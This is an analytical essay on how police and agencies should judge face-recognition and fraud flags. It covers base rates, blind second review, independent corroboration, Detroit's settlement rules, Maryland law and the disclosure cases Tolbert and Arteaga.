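Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, argues that people can neglect base rates in two separate ways. The probability that a flag is right equals its sensitivity times the base rate, divided by the share of people flagged. People can make the familiar mistake of giving the base rate too little weight, or they can forget to divide by how often the flag occurs. For example, a caseworker who remembers that one warning sign appeared in 90 fraud cases and another in nine may trust the first more, even if it appeared on 10,000 claims and the other on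 1,000, so that both are right 0.9% of the time. Experiments since the 1980s have found that people judge a frequent sign to be a stronger predictor than an equally reliable rare one.

Shavit's own contribution is a theory. He gives each of the two corrections a weight, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for applying it fully, and predicts that experimenters can change one weight without changing the other. Nobody has tested this prediction yet. He also shows that asking people to choose between possible outcomes for the same sign cannot reveal the second mistake, because how often the sign occurs affects all the options equally. By this reasoning, the diagnoses that von Felten and colleagues analysed could not reveal it. They also asked participants to estimate the probability as a percentage, which might reveal it, but they left those answers out of the paper.

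### Four experts and the wrong fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI. The FBI's software searched a database of tens of millions of people and returned 20 candidates. An FBI examiner decided that the fourth candidate, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield, had left the print. A second examiner and the head of their unit agreed.

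In April the Spanish police told the FBI that their own comparison was negative. The FBI kept to its conclusion and arrested Mayfield in May, although it had no record that he had recently left the country. A fingerprint expert appointed by the court also concluded that the print was his. The same day, the Spanish police announced that it belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield had spent two weeks in custody. The FBI apologised, and in 2006 the government paid him $2 million.

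The four experts' mistakes were related. If they had been independent, and each expert had a 10% chance of wrongly accepting the print, the chance of all four accepting it would have been one in 10,000. But all four were looking at a print that the software had picked from tens of millions because it was so similar, and the later experts knew that others had already made the identification. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the first examiner had reasoned backwards, starting to find features of Mayfield's print in the blurred print from Madrid after he had seen Mayfield's.

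The inspector general also found that the examiners did not know Mayfield's religion when they first identified him. They later learned that he was a Muslim who had represented a man convicted in a terrorism case, and this probably made them slower to reconsider after the Spanish police disagreed.

### A second reviewer who does not know the first answer

A second reviewer can help a great deal, but only if their mistakes differ from the first reviewer's. In the million-person scan, the first reviewer left 81 guilty people and 1,000 innocent people flagged. If an equally accurate second reviewer checks those files and makes independent mistakes, 73 guilty and 100 innocent people remain flagged, and precision rises from 7.5% to 42%. But if the second reviewer sees the first reviewer's decisions and clears only one in five of the innocent people, 800 of them remain flagged, and precision is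 about 9% even if the second reviewer clears nobody who is guilty.

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020) reports an experiment with 376 volunteers in which an earlier verdict on a pair of faces swayed people's judgements about equally whether the researchers attributed it to a person or a computer. This is good evidence for hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second, though the two would still not be fully independent because both would be looking at the same lookalike.

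### Hiding the score and the case file

Stewart and Kukucka suggest that face search software should hide its scores, shuffle the candidates and leave out their records. A reviewer would compare the faces and write down an answer. She could then see the score and revise her answer, and the file would record the change.

The best evidence for shuffling comes from an experiment on working fingerprint examiners, described by Stewart and Kukucka. Researchers secretly put search results in random order. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top, and more often declared it a match whether or not it was one.

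There is also good evidence that case facts sway experts. In another experiment Stewart and Kukucka cite, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. None of these experiments tested whether revealing the facts later leads to fewer wrongful identifications. Stewart and Kukucka expect the delay to make bias easier to see, but not necessarily to prevent it. The detective still needs some of these facts, such as where the candidate lives, before asking for an arrest.

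The case for hiding the score is weaker. Mueller and colleagues tested two groups of Londoners on 160 pairs of faces, of which only 16 showed different people. One group of 54 saw a face recognition system's similarity score, and the other, of 56, saw only its verdict, "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by about the same amount, but those who saw only the verdict became more inclined to answer "same person", and so more likely to miss mismatches. Those who saw scores changed their answers less when the score was close to the threshold, where the system was least certain.

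These results are compatible with Stewart and Kukucka's. Stewart and Kukucka used random scores, while Mueller and colleagues used a system that was right about every pair, so its scores were informative. An agency that hides the score but still tells the reviewer "the system found a match" may be choosing the worst option. It would do better to show her neither the score nor the match until she has recorded her own judgement, and then show a calibrated score. Hua and colleagues point out that statistically combining independent judgements from a person and an algorithm can be more accurate than either alone. This is possible only if the person answers before seeing the algorithm's result.

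### Fillers and planted cases

A reviewer looking at a candidate list gets no warning when she picks an innocent person, because every face on it is a possible suspect. Stewart and Kukucka propose adding *fillers*, faces of people who cannot be the culprit, such as lookalikes who died before the crime. If she picks a filler, the agency knows at once that she has made a mistake, and if she picks fillers often, she probably picks innocent candidates often too.

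Fillers give an accurate estimate of the error rate only if they look as much like the culprit as the software's candidates do. In the line-ups with a lookalike from the gallery of 24,000, the five fillers were the 21st to 25th closest faces in a gallery of 5,000. Students chose the lookalike 20% of the time and one of the fillers 42% of the time, or about 8.5% for each filler. An agency that used such fillers to estimate its error rate would have arrived at less than half the true figure. It could get closer by taking fillers from the same search run on a gallery of similar size that holds only people who could not have committed the crime.

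An agency can also plant whole cases whose answers it knows. White and colleagues suggest adding known matches to reviewers' daily work, which would show how many true cases they miss. Planted false flags would show how often they approve flags against innocent people. An agency needs a fair number of planted cases for a useful estimate. If a reviewer approves 10 of 100 planted false flags, her true rate of approving false flags is probably between 5% and 18%.

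Planting true cases might also counteract the low-prevalence effect, but it would take many of them. For true cases to make up 10% of the files in the million-person scan, the agency would have to add about 1,020 planted cases to its 10,089 flags. For them to make up half, it would have to add about 9,900, roughly doubling the reviewer's work. Reviewers who come to expect more true cases may also approve more false flags, so the agency should measure both missed true cases and approved false flags.

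Testers can easily plant test cases in face recognition because they can know for certain who is in a picture. A benefits agency could use files that auditors have already checked in full, such as those from SNAP's monthly sample. A school or chatbot company would probably struggle to find cases to plant, since nobody knows which worrying messages would have led to violence.

Planted cases would also let an agency tell reviewers how often its flags are right after review, but there is little evidence that knowing this helps. Participants in the experiment by Hua and colleagues knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time, and Mueller and colleagues told theirs that the system had been over 99.9% accurate in tests. Both groups overruled the system too often. Neither experiment used a system like the million-person scan, where knowing how often flags are right might stop a caseworker from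 treating a flag as proof, or might make her stop looking at the flags. Von Felten and colleagues think that grids of small figures showing how rare a disease is might help, because such pictures have improved people's judgements of medical risk.

### The EU's two-person rule

The EU's AI Act requires a second reviewer for one type of flag. Under Article 14, nobody may act on an identification from a *remote biometric identification* system unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Such a system recognises people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing them with a database. The rule therefore covers both live cameras and searches with a still picture. It does not cover fraud scores, flagged messages, or gates that check travellers against their own passports.

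National or EU lawmakers can also waive the rule for police, border control, migration and asylum authorities if they consider two checks disproportionate. Mistakes by these agencies are the most likely to get an innocent person detained. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it until 2 December 2027, along with the Act's other duties for this class of high-risk system.

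The Act requires the two people to verify the match separately, but it does not require the second to be unaware of the first one's answer. Its preamble says that one of them can be the person operating the system, and that a log of their separate checks can be enough. The FBI's identification of Mayfield could have met a lax reading of this requirement, since three trained people had confirmed it before his arrest.

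The measurements by Edakoth and colleagues give a rough idea of what the rule could achieve. In the 100 face searches, one untrained reviewer at the strict threshold raises precision from 40% to 68%. A second reviewer working independently raises it to 87%, but together they confirm only 45% of the true matches, so the police would lose more than half their correct leads. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, the police keep more correct leads, but precision stays at 68%.

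## What counts as independent support for a flag?

Even a careful second reviewer compares the same two faces as the first, so police policies on face searches usually tell officers to find other evidence before they arrest anyone. Officers can believe they have such evidence when they don't. A 2024 letter from the ACLU of Maryland to the state police lists six American cases in which police got a warrant after a false match because a person had also identified the suspect. The officers treated the identification as separate confirmation, but the person was shown the suspect only because of the match.

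### Comparing flagged people with each other

Further evidence supports a flag if it is more common among guilty people who were flagged than among innocent people who were flagged. In the odds form of Bayes' rule:

odds after the new evidence = odds after the flag × P(evidence | guilty and flagged) / P(evidence | innocent and flagged)

The vertical bar means "given that the person is". The fraction is a likelihood ratio like those for DNA matches, but it covers only people the system flagged. The new evidence is *independent* of the flag if both probabilities stay the same when unflagged people are included.

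The usual problem is the probability of seeing the evidence in flagged people who are innocent. A system flags them because they share a feature with the guilty, such as a face shape or a pattern of payments. Evidence that reflects the same feature will turn up far more often among them than among other innocent people, which pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1.

In the earlier example of 100 face searches, the top candidate was the culprit 40 times. Suppose a witness picks the culprit out of a line-up 50% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, but picks an innocent man 40% of the time if the software chose him for his resemblance to the culprit. Suppose also that phone records place 75% of culprits near the scene, but only 1.5% of innocent candidates.

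| Evidence against the top candidate | Found for the 40 culprits | Found for the 60 innocent people | Likelihood ratio | Chance he is the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face match only | 40 | 60 | – | 40% |
| Line-up, if he were an ordinary suspect | 20 | 6 | 5 | 77% |
| Line-up, as a lookalike | 20 | 24 | 1.25 | 45% |
| Phone near the scene | 30 | 0.9 | 50 | 97% |

These rates are illustrative, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. The witness is equally good in both line-ups, and the difference in the innocent suspects alone makes her choice almost useless as evidence.

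Phone records are strong evidence here because looking like a thief does not make anyone's phone more likely to have been near the theft. They would be weaker if the gallery held only people the local police had arrested, since many innocent candidates would live nearby. If 15% of the innocent candidates had been near the scene, the ratio would fall from 50 to 5. And if the police had found the suspect by asking a phone company which phones were in the area, the same records would have a ratio of 1. No type of evidence is always independent, because independence depends on how the system chose the person.

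Independent evidence can also be weak. In HMRC's child benefit pilot, 54% of the claimants flagged by travel data turned out to be ineligible. Payroll records, a separate source, cleared some of the flagged claimants, and 61% of the rest were ineligible. The lack of a payroll record was therefore new evidence of ineligibility, but its likelihood ratio was only about 1.4, because most of the eligible people on the list had no such record either.

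A detective can also weaken good evidence by choosing what to report. Suppose he makes five checks on a candidate, such as whether the man once lived in the area or drives a similar car. Each check fits half of culprits and one innocent person in ten, so a fit is five times as likely for a culprit, a ratio of 5. But 97% of culprits and 41% of innocent candidates will fit at least one of the five checks, a ratio of only 2.4. If the detective reports one fit without mentioning the four checks that failed, a reader will take the ratio to be 5, even though exactly one fit out of five points towards innocence.

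### Line-ups built around a lookalike

The students' choices in the experiment by Argueta and colleagues provide measured values for the two line-up rows. The likelihood ratio was about 6.7 for a suspect from the gallery of 500, which would raise the 40% to 82%, and about 2.7 for the gallery of 24,000, which would raise it to just under 65%. The 65% figure is well above the illustrative 45%, but police galleries are often hundreds of times larger than 24,000.

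Based on the same results, the ratio would have been about 6.5 if the lookalike from the gallery of 24,000 had stood out no more than the other faces. By this rough estimate, resemblance removed more than half of the line-up's value, even though the researchers had also chosen the other faces for their resemblance to the man.

A witness's failure to pick the suspect is evidence of innocence, and a detective who counts a pick as support for guilt should count this too. The students failed to pick the right man 45% of the time and the lookalike 80% of the time, so a failure to pick has a likelihood ratio of about 0.56. It would lower a 40% chance of guilt to about 27%.

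Donnelly and Friedman warn that a database hit can sway the police and witnesses who come after it, and this applies to face searches too. A fairly good remedy is to have the line-up run by an officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect, and not to tell the witness that a computer picked the suspect. But neither precaution addresses the risk that the witness will pick an innocent suspect because he looks like the culprit.

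A line-up gives more independent support to a DNA hit than to a face-search hit. The loci that laboratories compare have almost nothing to do with appearance, so a man who matches by coincidence should look no more like the culprit than other men do, unless he is a brother or other close relative of the real source.

An identification adds no independent support for a flag when the witness relies on the same footage that produced it. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020, became a suspect after software searched for a match to a blurry still from a shop's security camera. Police then showed a line-up that included his photograph to a theft-prevention contractor for the shop, who picked him. As the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* explains, the contractor had not been there on the day of the theft and had only watched the same poor footage.

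Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her in 2023 for a carjacking and robbery. According to the ACLU of Maryland, the police did nothing after the face search except run a photo line-up, although camera footage and witness interviews would easily have shown that the robber was not visibly pregnant. In a brief in her lawsuit, the ACLU (2024) argues that an identification that rests solely on a face search result is "inherently suggestive". American courts use "suggestive" for procedures that steer a witness towards one person, which usually means that the police did something wrong. But a line-up based on a face search can be suggestive even when the police follow every rule for a fair one.

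### *Osorio v. Kilmer*

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled on whether police may arrest someone on a face match alone. Alain Vizcay Osorio had spent time in jail on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. His complaint alleges that Kilmer relied on face recognition without properly checking the result, although department policy allowed officers to use matches only as leads.

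Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. He held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that a person has committed a crime, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). At this stage, he also denied Kilmer *qualified immunity*, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. Kilmer had argued that Osorio could not show such a violation. Meredith saw "good reason" to think that no court would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he came to suspect Osorio.

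The ruling was on whether to dismiss the case, and at that early stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and later evidence could show that he had other grounds for suspicion. A district judge's decision does not bind other judges, even in the same district, and an appeal court could reverse it. Other courts may still find the reasoning persuasive, and lawyers for people arrested after false matches will cite it.

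In *Osorio*, Meredith condemned an *uncorroborated* match, but his ruling, as ID Tech reports it, doesn't define corroboration. In Robert Dillon's case, the Florida investigator had a restaurant manager who said she was 100% sure of her identification. A court could accept everything in *Osorio* and still decide that a match plus a line-up is enough for probable cause, particularly since that standard doesn't require a suspect to be more likely guilty than not.

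The rule that a match needs support is not new to the police. In a lawsuit over an arrest in Reno, Nevada, the plaintiff's lawyers say the arresting officer testified in January 2026 that such an arrest needed corroboration, that this one had none and that it should never have happened, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. Detroit's 2019 policy told detectives in capital letters that a search result was not a positive identification, and officers were working under that policy when they arrested Woodruff four years later.

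### What Detroit agreed to

Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 in a 2024 settlement and accepted specific rules on arrests based on face matches. The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) attaches the settlement and the new police directives. Officers may not arrest anyone, or ask for an arrest warrant, solely because of a face match combined with a line-up identification. They must have "additional independent reliable evidence".

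Under a second rule, officers cannot put a suspect in a photo line-up until a supervisor has made sure that reliable evidence, independent of the match, indicates that the person committed the crime. Detectives must therefore find other evidence first. If they have already found the phone records in the example, the suspect's chance of being the culprit is 97%, and a tainted line-up raises it only to 97.7%, so the witness can do little harm. Without the rule, detectives tend to hold the line-up first, and a confident witness may persuade them to stop looking.

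To avoid shaping the witness's expectations, the directives also require that the officer showing the photographs not know which person is the suspect and show them one at a time, and nobody may tell the witness about the face search. Only people who saw the culprit in person count as witnesses, which would have ruled out the contractor in Williams's case. Officers may use face search only for serious violent crimes and the most serious home break-ins, so they could not have used it to find a shoplifter.

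The drafting has weak points. The line-up must not contain "an image derived from facial recognition", but if detectives found another photograph of the same man, he would look just as much like the culprit. The examples of acceptable further evidence include "eyewitness testimony", alongside phone data and DNA, without distinguishing between kinds of witness. Testimony from a witness who knew the robber from the neighbourhood and named him before the search would be excellent evidence, but testimony from one who recognised the suspect in a photograph that a detective brought to her door would not.

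Detroit's face recognition directive also tells the examiner who finds a lead to "corroborate" it with a second examiner and a supervisor. Both look at the same pictures, so their agreement only adds a second and third review. Scottish courts similarly accept two experts on one fingerprint as corroboration. Detroit does not let this kind of corroboration justify an arrest, but using the same word for these reviews and for the evidence that can justify an arrest may confuse detectives.

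The city may not weaken these protections for four years, until June 2028, and the court can enforce them until then. Detroit also agreed to audit every case between February 2017 and August 2023 in which a face search led to an arrest or a warrant. For each case, auditors had to record any line-up and any independent evidence, and notify prosecutors if there was no independent evidence. Such an audit can reveal wrongful arrests that never led to lawsuits and are missing from the count of 15 known cases.

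The ACLU would prefer a ban on all police use of the technology. But in *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*, its lawyer Nathan Wessler urges police forces elsewhere to adopt Detroit's rules if lawmakers there have not acted.

### Maryland, Kentucky and New Jersey

The Maryland General Assembly passed a face recognition law, *Senate Bill 182*, in 2024. Under the law, a match may not be the "sole basis" for probable cause or a positive identification. It can contribute only if it is supported by "additional, independently obtained evidence establishing probable cause or a positive identification".

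This can be read in two ways. On the strict reading, the additional evidence must establish probable cause without the match, so a judge would give the match no weight. On the loose reading, "independently obtained" describes how the police got the evidence. A line-up would then qualify, because detectives hold it on a different day and a different person makes the judgement. An eyewitness's choice is also the most obvious example of evidence that establishes "a positive identification". The wording therefore seems to allow the combination of a match and a line-up, which has put innocent people in jail, although a judge who understood the problem could reject it.

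Maryland's law required the state police to write a model policy that every force in the state using the technology must follow. In a letter, the ACLU of Maryland asked them to state that a line-up after a face search is not independent evidence. The letter quoted the legal scholar Henry Perritt, who wrote that a witness's corroboration may be so closely tied to the match that it "lacks independence". Its proposed wording goes a little further than Detroit's, because it would rule out a match combined with a line-up "or other human identification". That would cover the detectives' comparison of Kimberlee Williams's photograph with the bank's picture, and the similar comparison officers made in Alvi Choudhury's case.

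Maryland also generally bars face recognition results from criminal proceedings, except in warrant applications and preliminary hearings (Counsel Stack, *Maryland § 2-502*, 2026). Read literally, the statute keeps the match from the jury but does not bar a line-up identification that followed from it.

| Rule | What it requires besides the match | Could a tainted line-up satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
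| *Osorio* ruling | some corroboration | yes, as far as the wording goes |
| Kentucky model policy | something more than the search itself | yes |
| Maryland statute | "additional, independently obtained evidence" | probably, unless a court or the state police read it strictly |
| Detroit settlement | "additional independent reliable evidence" besides any line-up | no |
| ACLU's proposal for Maryland | independent evidence besides any human identification | no |

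The Kentucky entry is a Kentucky League of Cities (2025) template for police forces. Under it, a face search does not "by itself" establish probable cause for an arrest or a search warrant. The phrase "by itself" leaves the same gap as *Osorio*.

A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. ID Tech compares it to the policy in Florence, under which a match cannot establish identity on its own. If the bill does no more than that, it would not have protected Nijeer Parks, one of the six people on the ACLU of Maryland's list. New Jersey police arrested him after a false match and a mistaken human identification. To prevent a case like his, lawmakers would have to specify what does not count as independent support for a match.

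*The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) treats probable-cause requirements and limits to serious or violent crimes as separate kinds of state restriction. Limiting searches to serious crimes reduces the number of innocent people police might arrest, but it doesn't protect an innocent person who comes up in the remaining searches. If anything, that person is worse off, because the charge is more serious.

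### Do strict rules let culprits go?

The objection to rules like Detroit's is that some cases have no other evidence. A robber may leave his phone at home, wear gloves and meet only one witness. If the face search finds him and the witness picks him out, a strict rule prevents the arrest of a guilty man.

If police arrest every candidate whom a witness picks in the 100 searches, the illustrative line-up leads them to arrest 20 culprits and 24 innocent people. If they instead require evidence as good as the phone records, and such records exist in only a third of cases, they arrest 10 culprits and almost nobody innocent. The strict rule therefore prevents about 24 wrongful arrests but misses 10 more culprits. On these rough figures, someone who prefers the loose rule would have to think that missing a culprit is at least about 2.4 times as bad as arresting an innocent person.

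The figures from Argueta and colleagues' largest gallery are more favorable to the objection. Police would arrest 22 culprits and 12 innocent people, so the strict rule would lose 12 correct arrests and prevent about 12 wrongful ones. A reasonable person might well accept about one wrongful arrest for each extra correct one in a case of murder or serial rape, but few would for a stolen watch. The calculation treats every correct arrest as a solved case, but prosecutors still need to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a tainted line-up should not be enough for that.

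Often other evidence exists but nobody has looked for it. ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* quotes Phil Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, as saying that detectives who get a lead can still do "old-fashioned police work". Dillon and Choudhury both told police they had been elsewhere, and checking would have taken a few hours.

A more serious problem is that police may need a warrant to get the best evidence. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant, which requires probable cause, to see where someone's phone has been. Under Kentucky's template, a face match alone cannot justify a search warrant, so a detective there would need other evidence before he could ask for the records that would best show whether the match was right. Detroit's rule on independent evidence restricts arrests but not searches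 for records, so judges can decide whether a match justifies a narrow request for one evening's phone data. Detroit's rule seems better. A search of phone records intrudes on an innocent person's privacy, but it is far less harmful than a night in a cell, and it will usually clear him.

Data on *clearance rates*, the share of recorded crimes that police solve, would help measure how many cases go unsolved because of strict rules. Detroit's police must report each week how many face searches they ran and how many produced leads, but a lead may not solve the case. Neither this report nor the annual one has to count the leads that detectives dropped because they found no independent evidence. If the police followed up a sample of those dropped leads a year later, they could see how many of the people had since been linked to the crime by DNA or other new evidence, and how many had turned out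 to be elsewhere at the time.

Maryland's *House Bill 762* (2026) would loosen a different part of the rules by letting police investigating certain crimes run face searches on pictures from cameras outside people's homes. Doorbell cameras record many burglars and thieves, so police could well solve more cases. They would also run more searches on wide-angle pictures taken at night, and the statute's loose wording on corroboration would apply to all those searches.

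## Who must be told that a search was made, and what must they be told?

A judge can ask what corroborates a match only if the police reveal that there was one. *Osorio v. Kilmer* ruled against arrests based on an uncorroborated AI match, but the ruling is little help if the warrant application says only that someone "identified" the suspect. Reviewers, defence lawyers, jurors, the people flagged and the public also need to know about the search, though not all in the same detail or at the same time.

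### A model disclosure

Suppose detectives want a warrant for the phone records of Daniel Reed, whom they found through a face search after a shop robbery. The man and the numbers are invented. A useful disclosure could be short:

> We are investigating Mr Reed because of a face recognition search. The result is a lead, not an identification. An analyst used a still from the shop's camera, in which the robber's face is 40 pixels wide and turned to one side. She brightened the picture and changed nothing else. We attach the original. The software compared the picture with photographs of 1.2 million people and listed the 20 who looked most similar. We set no minimum score. Mr Reed came third, with 0.84. The first man, with 0.87, was in prison at the time. We have not ruled out the second, with 0.86. The scores are not probabilities. We put forward a name after each of our last 200 searches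 with pictures of this quality. The name was right 50 times and wrong 110 times, and in the other 40 cases we never found out. The shop assistant picked Mr Reed out of six photographs, but we had included him because the software found him similar to the robber, so her choice adds little evidence against him. Mr Reed lives 60 miles away and says he was at work. We have not yet asked his employer.

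The record of past searches matters most. Based on that record, the chance that a person the police put forward is the right one is between 25% and 45%, depending on how the 40 unresolved cases turn out, or 31% if those cases resemble the others. Without it, a judge could easily read 0.84 as an 84% chance that the person is the right one. A force that has never checked its leads should tell the judge that nobody knows how often those leads are right.

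At least 19 of the 20 people listed are innocent, and perhaps all of them are, because a search with no minimum score lists people even when none of them is the person in the photograph. The face is small and tilted, so error rates from tests on good photographs don't apply. A judge could ask about the second man as an alternative suspect.

Contrary evidence can outweigh the rest. If 60% of false candidates live that far away but only 5% of robbers do, Reed's address lowers the 31% to about 4%. That may still justify asking for one evening's phone records, but not arresting him. In Robert Dillon's case, the application allegedly quoted the 93% score but left out his denial and his distance from the crime.

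### Reviewers and edited pictures

A reviewer needs the same facts, but should get most of them only after she has recorded her own judgement. Before then, she should see the unedited picture and know that the right person may not be on the list.

Changing the search image can change what a match means. In 2017, New York detectives got no useful result from a blurry picture of a man stealing beer. One of them thought he looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with a photograph of Harrelson and arrested a man from the results, according to Clare Garvie's *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019). A reviewer told only that the software had found this man would not have known that it had matched his face to Harrelson's, not the thief's.

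### What the judge in *State v. Tolbert* did not know

In February 2024, someone shot Blake Story in the back in Cleveland, Ohio. Street cameras recorded the shooting but did not show the gunman's face clearly. Six days later, detectives watching live cameras saw a man whose build, hairstyle, clothes and walk were similar to the gunman's leave the area of a nearby apartment building and go to a shop. They sent stills from the shop's video to the Northeast Ohio Regional Fusion Center, a police intelligence unit, which searched for him with Clearview AI. The search returned eight photographs, including two of Qeyeon Tolbert, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025).

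The centre's email described Tolbert as a "likely match", and each page of the results carried a warning that they were only leads and were not to be used in any court filing. Detective Michael Legg then applied for a search warrant. He wrote that police had "received an identification" from the fusion centre and had learned that the man was on parole at Apartment 1. He did not mention face recognition, the other candidates or the warning. A judge signed the warrant the same day. Officers found a handgun and a black Adidas tracksuit in the apartment, and a grand jury charged Tolbert with murder.

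In January 2025 the trial judge excluded all the evidence from the search. He compared the fusion centre to an anonymous informant and said that an admission that the source was unreliable would have raised a "red flag". The state appealed, and in September the appeals court reversed his ruling in *State v. Tolbert*, in an opinion by Calabrese (2025).

The ruling was reversed because the trial judge had made none of the necessary findings. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a court must decide whether the officer made a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth and, if so, whether the rest of the application would have justified the warrant. Ohio courts also ask whether the officer presented an important inference of his own as a fact, because the judge reviewing the application then has no chance to test it. *Court Won't Require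 Judge To Explain Ruling Excluding AI-Obtained Evidence* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that an Ohio appeals court had declined in February to make the trial judge explain his ruling.

The appeals court sent the case back for the missing findings. It did not decide whether Legg had misled the judge, whether police must disclose face searches in warrant applications, or whether a match can contribute to probable cause. It also did not rule that the evidence was admissible.

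On 6 January 2026 the trial judge excluded the evidence again. This time he found that statements in the warrant application were deliberately false or showed reckless disregard for the truth, and that the rest of the application did not establish probable cause. The state appealed three days later, and the appeal was still pending in June, according to Hoodline's *Cleveland Cops Go All In on Face Scans* (2026). Only a trial court has found this warrant invalid, and its ruling does not bind other judges.

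In the new appeal, the state argues that the "identification" made no difference, because officers had watched the man use a front door that leads only to Apartment 1. The ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which supports Tolbert, replies that the warrant application didn't mention where the door led. Without the identification, nothing in the application connected the man to a particular apartment in the three-storey building. This is a strong reply, since the judge could assess only what the police had disclosed.

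The brief's other argument, that face recognition is too unreliable to identify anyone, is weaker in this case. Police had seen the man from the shop leave the area of this building before they knew his name, and the search then returned someone who, they say, was on parole there. Clearview's database holds more than 70 billion images from around the world, so a lookalike would rarely live at the same address. If the parole record is right, which Tolbert's lawyers dispute, the man in the shop was almost certainly Tolbert.

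The evidence that the man in the shop was also the gunman was less certain because it rested on his build, hair, clothes and walk. Tolbert's lawyers say that video from the night of the shooting shows the gunman entering and leaving a different building, which Legg left out of the application. Full disclosure would have strengthened the police's case that they had the right name, and let the judge question whether that person was the killer.

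### What the defence can demand

Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), American prosecutors must give the defence any favourable evidence important enough to affect the outcome. Courts have disagreed about how this applies to the other faces on a candidate list.

In 2015, undercover officers in Jacksonville, Florida, bought $50 worth of crack cocaine from a stranger, and one of them photographed him with a phone. An analyst searched the statewide system that the Jacksonville sheriff's office later used in Dillon's case. It returned several people, with Willie Lynch first. The software gave him one star, and the analyst later testified that she did not know how many stars were possible. She sent the detectives only Lynch's details, and they identified him as the seller. A jury convicted Lynch, and he received an eight-year sentence.

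Lynch argued that prosecutors should have given him the other candidates' photographs. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), a Florida appeals court ruled that he had not shown that the photographs would have changed the verdict. It reasoned that he could not show that the other people resembled the seller, and that the jurors had compared the officers' pictures of the seller with Lynch himself. The first reason is circular, because Lynch could hardly show a resemblance in photographs he had never seen. The second has some merit, but jurors would also have seen a strong resemblance if Lynch had been an innocent lookalike.

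A New Jersey appeals court avoided this circle in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). After an armed robbery in 2019, a state police intelligence centre searched for the robber's face and found no match. Detectives then sent the footage to the New York City police, whose search produced Francisco Arteaga as a possible match, and two witnesses picked him out of photo line-ups. His lawyers asked for:

- the name of the software, its source code and its error rates
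- the original picture and any edited versions
- the full candidate list, with ranks and scores
- details of the gallery
- the analyst's notes and qualifications

The trial judge refused, and the appeals court reversed. It reasoned that Arteaga needed this material to challenge the investigation and the witnesses' identifications, and that the technology was so new that nobody could tell whether the material would help him until his lawyers had seen it. The court did not decide whether face recognition is reliable or whether a jury may hear about a match, and courts outside New Jersey don't have to follow the ruling. The ACLU has also filed a brief on the same kind of disclosure in *State v. Miles*, before New Jersey's Supreme Court.

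The error rates, the candidate list and the size of the gallery would probably help a defendant more than the source code, which shows little about how often a neural network confuses strangers. The first search's failure to find Arteaga could also be evidence that he was not the robber, but only if the New Jersey gallery held a good photograph of him.

A right to see the candidate list is useless if the police have not kept it. In a Minnesota burglary case, an analyst ran a still from security footage through FaceVACS, a face search program, and got 20 booking photographs. She ruled some out, gave investigators Gerald Archambault's name and did not keep the results. In 2024 Judge Andrew Gordon excluded the face recognition evidence because the software and the process around it did not reliably produce accurate results. He let the prosecution continue because a separate tip had also named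 Archambault. His order is attached to the ACLU's brief in *Tolbert*.

Many defendants never learn that a search was made. The ACLU cites a 2024 investigation by the Washington Post, whose reporters obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations in 15 states and found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software. Tolbert's lawyers could challenge the warrant only because the prosecutor eventually gave them the results of the search.

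### What jurors hear

Jurors may hear nothing about a search even when the police disclose it to everyone else. In *Tolbert*, the state said it did not intend to present face recognition evidence at trial. Prosecutors can instead call a witness who picked the defendant out of a line-up. To decide how much weight to give her choice, jurors need to know that software chose him for the line-up because he looked like the culprit, how many people it searched and who else it listed. The jury in John Puckett's trial never learned of the database search that found him, or of the 1 in 3 figure that his lawyers wanted to present.

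A proposed US rule of evidence, Rule 707, addresses a different gap. American judges check the reliability of expert testimony under Rule 702, but that rule does not clearly apply when a non-expert witness reports what an AI system concluded. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a witness who merely "pressed the button" to run a face search. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit.

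Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability tests to such evidence. The federal judiciary published a draft in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Many commentators objected that the draft's term "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule yet and changed the term to "artificial intelligence". Under the revised draft, the side presenting the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, and would have to notify the other side in advance.

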